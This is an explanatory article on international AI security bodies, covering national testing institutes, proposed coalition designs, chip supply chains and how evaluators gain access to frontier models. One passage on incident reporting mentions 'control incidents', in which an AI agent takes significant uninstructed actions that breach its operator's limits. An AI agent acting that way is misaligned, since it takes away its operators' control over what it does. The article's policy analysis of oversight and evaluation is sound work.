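# International AI security bodies and how to design them, including coalitions of states

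## What an AI security body does and which ones exist

An international AI security body is an organisation through which several governments would jointly study the most serious dangers of artificial intelligence and prepare for them. Most such bodies are still proposals, but some of the parts exist. Britain and the United States each run a government office that tests the most capable AI models, the European Union has an office that can also fine the companies that make them, and these offices meet with those of seven other countries in a network. Proposals go further, to shared laboratories, shared secrets, inspections and, in a few cases, the power to stop a company from training a model. They differ on which states should belong, what the body could demand of companies and who should control it.

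### Frontier models, AI security and regulation

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a letter. A company makes such a model by running a very large calculation over text and other data. The chips and data centres that do this are called compute, and the result is a set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so copying them is nearly the same as stealing the model. The frontier keeps moving, which makes it hard for lawmakers to set the fixed threshold they need. The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the amount of calculation as a proxy, presuming that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

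AI security is protection against severe harm from AI, whether the harm comes from misuse, theft of models, hostile states or loss of control (a system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop). It covers a model that can guide a poorly trained group through making a pathogen, even if the model serves its customers well. It does not cover a chatbot that gives a customer wrong tax advice, which is a product-safety problem.

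In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a Hoover Institution essay, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) urged the United States and its allies to jointly assess what hostile states and other dangerous actors could do with the most advanced AI. They proposed an "intermediary" body that would work inside and outside the AI companies, assess threats for governments and protect the companies' secrets.

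They draw the line between product safety and defence slightly differently from everyday usage. Product evaluation, as they use the term, starts from a model that a company means to release, and it includes how bad actors might misuse that model. Threat evaluation starts from the adversary. It covers models that nobody sells, which a hostile government might train on military or police data, and it may require evaluators to build models specifically for their capacity to do harm. Companies have little reason to do this work, since it is unlikely to be profitable and they lack the classified intelligence to do it well. The two kinds of evaluation still overlap a great deal, both in the tests and in the help that evaluators need from companies.

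Regulation is a separate function: a regulator enforces binding rules and penalises companies that break them. Zelikow and colleagues would leave this to national authorities and keep the intermediary independent of them, though it would pass on relevant information. This separation is a design choice, and the EU's AI Office both examines models and enforces the law.

### What such a body can do

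Most of the other functions depend on assessing threats. The main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Serious evaluators use special prompts, added software tools or further training to try to draw out the most dangerous performance that a determined enemy could get, a practice known as capability elicitation. Zelikow and colleagues think a public body must be able to judge the quality of the costly tests that companies run, but need not repeat them all. They also want evaluators to report risks and let democratic government weigh them against the benefits.

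Testing has become harder as companies release agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluation, gave the example of an agent that books a flight (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, November 2026). Older tests checked only whether the final booking was right, but a tester who does not read every step can miss a serious mistake made along the way.

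After studying a threat, an AI security body can develop countermeasures, because the people who study a threat closely often know what would stop it. The Hoover essay compares this work to vaccine research, where scientists handle dangerous pathogens, and sometimes make them, in high-containment laboratories. The AI equivalent might be a defensive model that engineers adapt with classified intelligence or with signals from government networks. Of the functions governments could take on without new law, developing countermeasures is probably the most expensive and the hardest to share with another state.

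A security body can publish technical guidance on how to test or protect a model well, without obliging anyone to comply. A recent example is *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, and "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. Guidance can gain legal weight later. Zelikow and colleagues would start with voluntary protocols, use them to define safe harbours (conduct that protects a company from liability) and turn them into formal standards as the science matures. Judges in liability cases already draw on expert analyses and industry standards. If a public institute found that a model's catastrophic risks far outweighed its usefulness, the maker could face claims large enough to bankrupt it,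 even without a regulator's involvement.

A body can also collect reports of failures from companies and warn others that might suffer the same. In October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies asked companies to share details of near misses and of "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits.

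Verification means checking by agreed means that a state or company keeps its commitments, which might concern the size of a training run or the guarding of a data centre. It differs from evaluation, which measures a model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) counts audits, evaluations, certificates and licences among the means of verification. Verification currently lags behind the commitments being made. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord with voluntary commitments on model controls and audits (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Some six weeks later, the Associated Press reported, the administration had still not said how it would monitor those commitments.

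The strongest function an AI security body can have is restricting AI development. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a literature review, lists bans, moratoria, licences, export controls and registers of key materials as ways to do this. The campaign group PauseAI, for instance, wants an international agency whose approval would be required for any training run above a certain size. A milder option is a suppliers' group, in which states that control key inputs to a technology agree on the conditions for exporting them. For AI, the obvious input is advanced chips.

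Testing, guidance and incident reporting can all be voluntary for companies, and in Britain and the United States they largely are. Verification requires consent that the inspected party can't simply withdraw when the findings are unwelcome, and restriction requires law.

### The bodies that exist in December 2026

An AI security institute is a government office that tests frontier models and studies their risks, whatever its official name. Frequent name changes have caused confusion. The US office, for example, opened as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026.

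| Body | Founded | Legal basis | Powers over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | November 2023 | Government decision; part of the science and technology department | None to compel; access by agreement |
| US CAISI, now CAISSI | November 2023 | Executive decision; part of the Commerce Department | None to compel; access by agreement |
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | Decision of the European Commission; AI Act | Can demand information, test models, order withdrawal and fine |
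| The Network | November 2024 | Political agreement among ten members | None |

The British institute grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 and has had "security" in its name since February 2025. Zelikow and colleagues observed in December 2024 that the new institutes had "relatively modest legal authorities" and that most of the money and expertise were still in a handful of companies. They thought Britain might nonetheless be ahead of the United States in sensitive security evaluations, because it had already linked its institute with its security services. CAISI, its American counterpart, receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

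CAISI is part of NIST. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary told it to write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). A House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would write the centre into statute, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until Congress passes such a law, an administration can reshape the office as it likes.

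Its access to models is also voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A House bill of November 2026 would make such reviews mandatory for the most powerful models, but would give access to the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, rather than CAISI.

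CAISI, the American office, has had a difficult year. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed claims by unnamed insiders that the administration had told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report of plans to transfer three senior officials. By November, the Associated Press found, the centre had no permanent head and reported informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence its findings, while others expect that closeness to the president will bring it attention and money. Much of this rests on anonymous sources, though outsiders can see that test results are no longer being published, and Congress began asking about this in August. CAISI still publishes on how to test models,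 including the draft guidance on uplift released on 24 November, but not its test results, which a foreign partner would most want to have.

The EU AI Office is a different kind of body because it has legal powers behind it. The European Commission created it by a decision of January 2024, and the AI Act, passed later that year, supplied the powers. Through the office, the Commission can require the maker of a general-purpose model to hand over documents, can evaluate the model itself, and can order the maker to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the maker up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act as adopted allowed the Commission to use these powers from 2 August 2026.

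The Network links these offices. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to create it, and it began work that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are the EU and nine countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, as announced in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British institute, the American centre and the Network all dropped "safety" from their names within a year.

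The Network is best understood as a forum of national offices. NIST describes it as made up of government bodies, and neither the American nor the British account lists any staff, budget or authority belonging to the Network itself. The Network completed its first guidance document around a meeting in Seoul in 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists accompanying papers from individual members: Singapore's institute wrote on testing whole systems, Canada's on what evaluators should disclose, and France's on priorities when resources are short. Members have also run joint tests with their own staff. The Network has no resources of its own to replace what a government stops sharing.

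### Two catalogues of possible institutions

The debate about how to design an international body began before most of these offices opened. Ho and colleagues, a group of eleven from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, wrote when the forerunner of the British institute was still a proposed taskforce. They identified eight functions, four concerned with research and access to technology and four with making and enforcing rules. Existing international efforts covered only a few of these, and no one was monitoring compliance, for example. They grouped the functions into four model institutions, each with precedents and a known weakness.

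A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what scientists agree on, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate, but it would have little settled research to draw on and would attract political pressure. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the civil aviation body ICAO. It would struggle to keep up with the technology and to give states a reason to join. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy access to advanced AI for societies that lack it, much as the alliance Gavi does with vaccines, but a general-purpose model that helps a hospital may also help a weapons programme. An AI Safety Project would bring together researchers and compute, like the physics laboratory CERN. It might fail to get access to companies' models,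 and it could draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful.

Maas and Villalobos reviewed a wider set of 49 proposals and sorted them into seven models: building scientific consensus, building political consensus and norms, coordinating policy, enforcing standards or restrictions, stabilisation and emergency response, joint research, and distributing benefits or access. The four institutions described by Ho and colleagues fit this scheme fairly easily, though the Governance Organization covers both coordination and enforcement. Proposals for enforcement are especially common, and many of them amount to an "IAEA for AI". Maas and Villalobos are more cautious about the prospects, noting that states have lately preferred to extend existing norms and organisations to new problems, and that the United States has moved from treaties towards non-binding agreements.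 They also report a critic's point that almost two decades of international scientific assessments preceded the IPCC.

The panel behind the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI closely resembles the scientific commission. By December 2024 it included thirty countries, among them China. The testing institutes fit the catalogues less well. Neither catalogue has a category for an office that tests companies' unreleased models for governments, partly in secret, and Ho and colleagues treat evaluation as one strand of safety research. The intermediary proposed in the Hoover essay starts from that kind of office. Many of the precedents in the catalogues, including the IAEA and ICAO, are universal bodies, open to all states. The intermediary would be a coalition body, open only to states that meet set conditions, and its most sensitive work would be limited to a core group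 of a few members.

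## Why the work would span several countries: companies, workforces and supply chains

Zelikow and colleagues want the intermediary to be a coalition body from the start, able to operate in several countries. They call this design "politically wise and functionally necessary" because of how AI companies are set up, whom they employ and where their hardware comes from. The essay gives these reasons in half a sentence and returns to them only in passing. A multinational body is politically wise if it wins support that a national one would lack, but it is functionally necessary only if a national office could not do the work even with whatever agreements it can make abroad, which is much harder to show. Judging by figures from 2025 and 2026, controlling the supply of chips probably does require a multinational body, while testing models probably does not.

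### American companies with customers abroad

Outside China, most leading developers are American. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is unusually well documented because it listed its shares in 2026 and had to publish its accounts. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gives Delaware as its legal home and San Francisco as its head office. Anthropic also has subsidiaries and operations in Britain, the EU, Canada and the Asia-Pacific region, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, is based in London, but its parent company is in California.

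Customers are more widely spread than owners. In September 2025 nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). But the United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's 2025 sales, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The two figures can differ this much because subscriptions brought in only $789 million of nearly $4.6 billion, and most of the rest came from customers who pay by usage, presumably mostly businesses.

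People in many countries would suffer if a frontier model went wrong or criminals got hold of it, so their governments have good reason to want the test results. Those governments don't necessarily have to do the testing themselves, because the model is much the same wherever it is sold, and one good evaluation is useful in all those countries. Each country may still need to do some testing for its own language and laws, but a model's ability to help with a pathogen or a cyberattack hardly varies by market. Foreign customers are therefore mainly a reason to share results, which two offices can do under a memorandum of understanding. Britain and the United States had already signed one by the time the Hoover essay appeared.

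Where the models come from also complicates the case for a coalition. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economist's study of how concentrated each layer of the AI industry is, uses a sample of 164 frontier models released in 2025. Chinese organisations released 79 of them, American organisations 68, and organisations in the rest of the world 17. American organisations therefore released four in five of the models from outside China. The sample includes many models besides the few most advanced, and it does not rank them by quality. Even so, most of the models that a coalition without China wanted to test would come from one member, the United States.

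Neither an American office nor an allied one is likely to see Chinese models with openly available weights before release, though either can download and test them afterwards. These models drew about 66 per cent of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers reach many companies' models, although Akimitsu warns that this is a snapshot of one platform. Adding allies would provide more people to test the models but would not improve anyone's access to them.

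The argument from companies may become stronger if data centres move abroad. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing. The suppliers with large contracts are mostly American, including Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, but they can still put machines in other countries, and difficulty getting electricity in the US may lead them to do so. A typical new American power plant waits about five years for a grid connection, according to figures Akimitsu collects, while data centres' share of US electricity could rise from 4.4 per cent in 2023 to between 6.7 and 12 per cent in 2028.

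Zelikow and colleagues wrote that the United States "may not be able to" solve this problem alone, in a passage on building permits for data centres which notes that companies were already looking overseas. Their remark concerns land and power, not whether American evaluators have the skill to work alone. If much frontier training did move abroad, host governments would control physical access to the sites, and an American office would need their consent to inspect or guard them. However, the essay expects that only a few governments could protect such sites well enough, so a separate agreement with each might be enough.

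### Multinational staff

Zelikow and colleagues write that top talent is scarce and multinational, and that enough workers will have to believe that their mission makes many countries safer rather than merely serving one of them. Their essay gives no figure for the share of leading researchers who are foreign-born or work abroad, and no evidence about what researchers believe.

Company disclosures only loosely support the point about hiring. Anthropic warned investors that changes to immigration policy in the United States and elsewhere could make it harder to recruit and keep highly qualified staff. It also listed visa actions against its staff as a possible form of hostile government action. IANS reports that the industry relies heavily on Indian engineers with H-1B visas, the US permit for skilled foreign workers. In 2025 Anthropic planned to triple its workforce outside the United States,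 with more than 100 new posts across Dublin, London and Zurich and a first Asian office in Tokyo. This evidence doesn't show what share of the workforce is international, and it covers engineers in general, a much larger group than the people who can design a difficult evaluation.

Classified work is the first practical problem for a security body. Governments usually share secrets only with their own citizens, and American arms export rules restrict what technical data foreigners may see. Zelikow and colleagues expect such practices and laws to obstruct work in a coalition. These restrictions also hinder a national office, which loses some of the best candidates if it employs only citizens on its most sensitive tests. A coalition body with common vetting could, in principle, employ a British researcher in California or an American one in London without negotiating a new exemption each time.

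That would be a real gain, but a core circle of the United States, Britain and a few close allies would still have to exclude, or specially vet, many of the foreigners who now work in American laboratories, because they come from countries outside the circle. The industry relies on Indian engineers, for example, and India is not a member of the Network. A national government can also grant exemptions or change its visa rules on its own. For recruitment alone, I expect ordinary immigration reform would do more than a new international organisation.

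Morale is harder to judge. American companies already attract people from many countries, so working under one flag does not put everyone off. But a researcher from Seoul or Bangalore might well refuse to build the deliberately harmful models that threat evaluation may need if only the United States stood to gain. The same person's willingness to do it for a coalition would probably depend on how the coalition used the results. A national office could earn researchers' trust by sharing its warnings widely, and a ten-member body could lose it by serving mainly its largest member. The essay's assertion is plausible but untested, and hiring and resignation records from the British and American institutes would be a better guide.

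### One chip from the Netherlands to a data centre

The evidence on supply chains is much better. An advanced chip for training AI is designed by an American company, most likely Nvidia, though *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) also names AMD and Broadcom as important designers. The factory that makes the chip needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print circuits onto silicon. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds these machines.

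ASML's machines go to few factories. The most important belong to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips designed by other firms. South Korea's Samsung can also make leading-edge processors, and America's Intel is trying to win more outside customers, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the total number of fabrication plants needed for AI chips at fewer than 20.

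The processor then needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit close to it and feed it data quickly. Only three companies supply this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC usually joins the memory and the processor into one working unit, a step called advanced packaging. Other firms mount the finished chips on boards and in server racks in Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico. This assembly stage is much harder to trace because it involves so many components and suppliers. The racks then go to a data centre, often one that belongs to a large cloud company.

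Akimitsu measures the steps with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use. The index squares each supplier's share of the market, adds up the squares and multiplies by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' market shares, scaled so that a monopoly scores 10,000. American authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. TSMC's 90 per cent share of advanced packaging gives 0.9² × 10,000, or 8,100, before counting its small rivals. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration.

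| Step | Main suppliers | Leading share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom (US) | 86% (one firm) | – | – |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) | 92% in Taiwan | – | – |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
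| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Cloud services | Three large cloud companies | 63% (together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |

The Taiwanese share of fabrication comes from a 2021 study and may have changed, and the cloud figure measures revenue, not the location of data centres. The general pattern of concentration is unlikely to depend on either figure. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59.

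A few governments acting together could monitor nearly all the world's advanced AI chips as they leave the factory, or withhold them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests starting with memory, processor fabrication, packaging and server assembly, along with key inputs such as EUV machines. It describes this as feasible, but notes that China is building its own supply chain. Cooperation between countries seems "functionally necessary" for this kind of work, because American officials have no general right to enter a factory in Taiwan or South Korea, while local officials do.

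The supply chain is a weak argument for a shared testing body, because an evaluator needs access to a model and enough computing power to run it, but doesn't need to know who made the chips. The Hoover essay more or less concedes this. It names six places that dominate the hardware supply chain outside China: the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. Britain, the partner with which the United States was already testing models, is not on the list. Taiwan and Israel are, but they don't belong to the Network, and the Netherlands takes part only through the EU. Zelikow and colleagues also state that choosing the core participants is a separate question from where to make chips or build data centres. They propose a suppliers' group for the hardware, in a wider circle, and the supply chain is a good argument for that group.

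Gallium shows that dependence alone cannot determine which countries should have a seat. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary supply of this metal, which is used to make chips. It began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. If dependence decided membership, China would have as good a claim to a seat as the Netherlands, but the Hoover essay would exclude it from the core. Governments can respond to dependence by cooperating, but also by stockpiling, buying elsewhere or building their own plants.

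### Could the United States act alone?

The United States holds most of what an AI security body would want to examine, and most of the money behind it. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has promised to buy roughly $750 billion worth of computing before the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Anthropic's offering raised about 8,000 times the annual budget of CAISI, the American testing office, and any ally's contribution would add little to sums this large.

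Washington also has the legal means to act. Zelikow and colleagues read the Defense Production Act as letting the president claim priority over chips, energy and software for defence work, and even commandeer Nvidia's production. On their reading, it also gives him broad authority to find out what any company is doing in the field, and the power to compel firms to take part. The United States may also be able to claim jurisdiction, within its own borders, over foreign-made goods that contain American designs or technology. Companies might contest this reading in court, but a determined administration could probably order tests and find the chips to run them without waiting for a vote or trusting a foreign government with its secrets. It could then decide which allies to tell, or which of them may use the models.

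Other governments can also act alone. The EU, for example, can already use its powers under the AI Act without belonging to any joint body. An advocate of acting alone can fairly ask what a new organisation would add to domestic testing in the US and national regulation elsewhere.

The usual argument for working across several countries is that allies hold the chokepoints in the supply chain. *Allies and partners*, an Atlantic Council brief (Scott and Pan, 2026), lists four American weaknesses that allies could help to address: semiconductor fabrication, high-bandwidth memory, critical minerals and open-source models. The US government can use the Defense Production Act to redirect chips that Nvidia already has, but not to make a factory in Taiwan produce more of them. Anthropic's prospectus notes that advanced chipmaking is concentrated in Taiwan and warns of the risk from tension with China.

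An ally that supplies a cheap but irreplaceable input gets its leverage from being able to refuse to sell. It gains little by charging more, because the cost of the finished product rises by only roughly the percentage increase in the input's price multiplied by the input's share of the cost. If an input makes up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price adds about a tenth of a per cent. Akimitsu concludes that the danger with minerals such as gallium is losing the input altogether.

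If an ally refused to supply the United States, the effect would come late because data centres would keep running on the chips they already have, while a supplier such as TSMC would lose some of its best customers at once. The two sides also depend on each other. In *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, a RAND report, Giambertoni (2026) considers the export controls on ASML's sales to China necessary but points out that they reduce the revenue that pays for research on which American hardware relies. The allies' position may also weaken with time. Micron already makes high-bandwidth memory, and if Intel succeeds in its plans, the United States will need Taiwan a little less.

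The chokepoints are good evidence that the United States cannot manage entirely without allies, but not that it needs a joint institution with them, because it can bargain with each supplier separately. It is already doing so. Scott and Pan cite recent agreements with India, on regulation and digital infrastructure, and with Japan, partly on critical materials. A Dutch government that wanted to see American test results could try to make shipments of lithography machines conditional on access, but it would have to be willing to hold up the shipments.

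One common argument for a joint body is that its members don't have to negotiate separately with each other. The Network's ten members would need 45 bilateral agreements, one for each pair. But if most of the valuable models are in one country, the others mainly need agreements with that country, which would take only nine. A joint body would replace more agreements if frontier development spread to more countries, or if the members had secrets of comparable value to exchange. Although the members' capital is unequal, their secrets about testing may be of comparable value, because the British institute is much better funded than its American counterpart.

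The better case for a joint body is political. According to Scott and Pan, allied governments are sceptical of American intentions and worry that the United States could use a "kill switch" on AI systems they rely on to extract concessions. Giambertoni regards European wariness as a legitimate response to an asymmetry that has built up over time. A bilateral deal offers such governments little reassurance, because a new US administration can drop it. They would prefer a standing right to see results, with staff and money that do not depend on a single government. But the United States would have to grant that right, and it has less reason to do so than any other country because companies and capital are concentrated there.

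Giambertoni thinks existing transatlantic channels handle dialogue, research and market access reasonably well, but have not produced a formal partnership that short-term politics cannot easily upset. The report compares four possible futures, which differ in how open advanced models are and in whether the profits go to general-purpose or specialised AI. Common work on evaluation, testing and standards is likely to be useful in all four, as is making the supply of lithography more resilient. Two offices can do much of this common work by agreeing on the same methods. They would need a permanent organisation for continuous, shared work, such as keeping a register of chips or running a laboratory with staff from several countries. Scott and Pan would start smaller, with the United States and Britain building on the Network by sharing their evaluation results with other countries. That requires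 no treaty and very little money, so it would be an inexpensive way to test whether governments are willing to do more.

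## How the body gets access to companies and their models

Governments can share test results only for models they have been allowed to test. Neither the British nor the American testing office can compel a developer to hand over an unreleased model, so the companies normally decide what evaluators see. But the US government can overrule the companies, as it did in June 2026, when for more than two weeks it barred every foreigner from two of the most capable models.

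### From a company's model to a government's warning

Companies and governments each hold information that they are reluctant to give the other. A company has its model and the know-how behind it, which its rivals want. A government has intelligence about what hostile states and criminals are planning, which it can't circulate among a company's research staff. As an intermediary, the body would let the two sides bring this information together.

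In Zelikow and colleagues' design, a company gives the evaluators access to its model, ideally before release. The evaluators, who know what the government knows about likely enemies, try to make the model do what those enemies would want. This may mean training it further on data that only governments have, such as classified reports, police records or readings from government networks. The evaluators report the results to governments, which decide how to respond. At every stage, the body has to keep the company's trade secrets from its competitors.

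Suppose an intelligence service learns that a criminal group is studying the control systems of one kind of water treatment plant. The AI company has never heard of the group and hasn't tested its model for this risk. An evaluator with a security clearance checks whether the model would help the group, finds that it would, and tells the governments concerned. They can warn the plants' operators, and the evaluator can ask the company to tighten its safeguards in that area without naming the group. Nobody in government needs to learn how the company trained the model.

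The model and the government's intelligence have to be on the same computer. The company can copy its model to a government machine, and in 2024 there were signs that the United States was building up secure computing for such work at the Oak Ridge and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories. But copying the model gives thieves another place to steal its weights. Alternatively, the government can bring its secrets into the company. Zelikow and colleagues mention that companies might set up special subsidiaries for national security work, but expect such subsidiaries to be costly and to complicate management.

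### Separate from regulators, led by civilians, dependent on companies

Zelikow and colleagues want the intermediary to have only an "arm's-length relationship" with regulators. In a coalition, those regulators would answer to several governments, each with its own interests. Without some separation, a company that opened its model to the intermediary would in effect open it to all of them. A company also has a reason to show testers less if it expects them to get it fined. This seems to happen in practice. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, says AI companies are reluctant to give the EU AI Office access because it is a regulator.

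The intermediary can't be completely separate from regulators, because it must also be able to give them relevant information. If it reports that a model is dangerous, a regulator may well act on that, and the company knows this in advance. The founding agreement would have to settle whether regulators receive only the conclusion or also the test records and company documents behind it, and whether a regulator could use its own legal powers to demand anything withheld.

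The main argument for civilian leadership is that it helps hold a coalition together. Britain and the United States both put their institutes in civilian departments, and Zelikow and colleagues are reluctant to second-guess that choice. National security agencies' habits and rules hinder work with foreigners, while a civilian body can deal with a wider range of concerns and may keep political support in several countries. The evaluators would still need close links with intelligence and defence agencies, and Zelikow and colleagues warn of strain between the two.

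Zelikow and colleagues favor a public-private partnership because they see no prospect that public institutions will match the companies' capital, staff and knowledge. They expect private companies to do most of the work, while governments keep enough expertise to judge it.

Companies would want something in return for security work, which would use computing time and scarce staff they could put into products. Zelikow and colleagues suggest long-term contracts that do not depend on each year's budget. In exchange, a company should not be able to use government support to gain an unfair advantage over competitors. The United States dealt with this danger in older industries by limiting which other businesses a favoured firm could own.

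### American legal powers and where they stop

The plan by Zelikow and colleagues rests mainly on the Defense Production Act, which could also let the president commandeer chips. They find the authority for the partnership itself in Title III, which lets the president support the rapid transfer of emerging technologies from commercial research to national defence. The Act's power to obtain information from companies probably matters most for an evaluator, although a right to information about a model may not include a right to run it.

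The essay nonetheless advises against relying too much on nationalisation or "blunt coercion". A company ordered to hand over a model can still withhold the help that makes a test useful, such as access to an engineer who knows why the model behaves oddly. Orders are also easy to reverse. The essay cites President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI as an example of the president's power under the Act, and notes that the memorandum has the force of law only until a later president rescinds it.

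These powers are much weaker abroad. The president can give orders to Anthropic or to Google's parent company, but nothing in the essay suggests that he could make a developer open its laboratory if its owners, staff and machines were all in France. The coalition would have to rely on French law or the developer's consent.

Even within the United States, the Act gives rights only to the American government, not to its allies. A British evaluator would get access only if the American government chose to share it. American law can affect foreigners much more directly through export controls, which forbid American companies to supply them.

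### Agreement, statute, contract or a desk inside the company

Most testing so far rests on voluntary agreement, which is quick to arrange and easy to adapt to a new model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists commitments that go well beyond the few weeks of access to a finished model that testers usually get. The company promised the US government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised technical staff to work with government evaluators, a "significant compute allocation" for testing, and early warning of serious misuse. Anthropic made these commitments to one government, at the end of a dispute in which that government had taken two of Anthropic's products off the market.

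The American executive order of June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of early access, which is also voluntary. The administration had reportedly wanted 90 days but accepted 30 after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). RUSI asks whether 30 days is what a cybersecurity review needs or "simply the period that proved negotiable". The threshold for which models qualify is classified, so outsiders can't check how the government applies it.

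The EU's AI Act provides the clearest statutory route to access. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf, and the conditions are public. Some practical questions remain open. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but nobody has defined "sufficient".

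A contract can be more exact, naming who may use the model, how long they may keep their records, and the deadline for reporting a security breach. Governments are also large customers and can make access a condition of buying. But they can use the same leverage to oppose limits on their own use of AI. Chatham House reports that on 5 June 2026 a national security directive told US agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

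Evaluators can also work inside the company, as Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to allow in September 2026. This is the closest of the four routes to the Hoover idea of a body that works "inside and outside" the companies. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training, see the company's own test results as they arrive and question the people who ran the tests. An evaluator who receives a finished model shortly before launch can do little of this, and has to report when a delay would be expensive.

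Embedded evaluators also depend heavily on their host companies for workspace, system access and most of their daily contact. A company's pledge to accept them is voluntary unless a contract or law backs it. The important terms are who chooses and pays the evaluators, what they may report without the company's permission, and whether the company can remove them. For a coalition body, it also matters whether citizens of every member state can take the posts.

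### How much evaluators see, and how to protect it

Whichever route evaluators take, they may only be able to type questions into a model and read its answers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI paper, uses a scale of three access levels. The research, funded by Google, drew on three workshops in late 2025 and the views of 39 experts. The paper covers access for private evaluators and independent researchers to closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. It leaves out access for governments, but the technical levels would be the same for an evaluator from a public institute.

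| Level | What the evaluator can use | What this allows | A main danger | Some protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | The model's answers and basic documents | Basic outside checks | A rival collects answers in bulk to train a copy | Limits on use, logging, logins that expire |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also some internal data, further training of the model and fuller documents | Better elicitation of dangerous abilities | An intruder alters the model or learns its weaknesses | Sealed test environments, access for one task only |
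| AL3, "white-box" | Everything, including weights and training data | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk | Someone steals the model itself | Secure hardware from which nobody can export data, staff screening |

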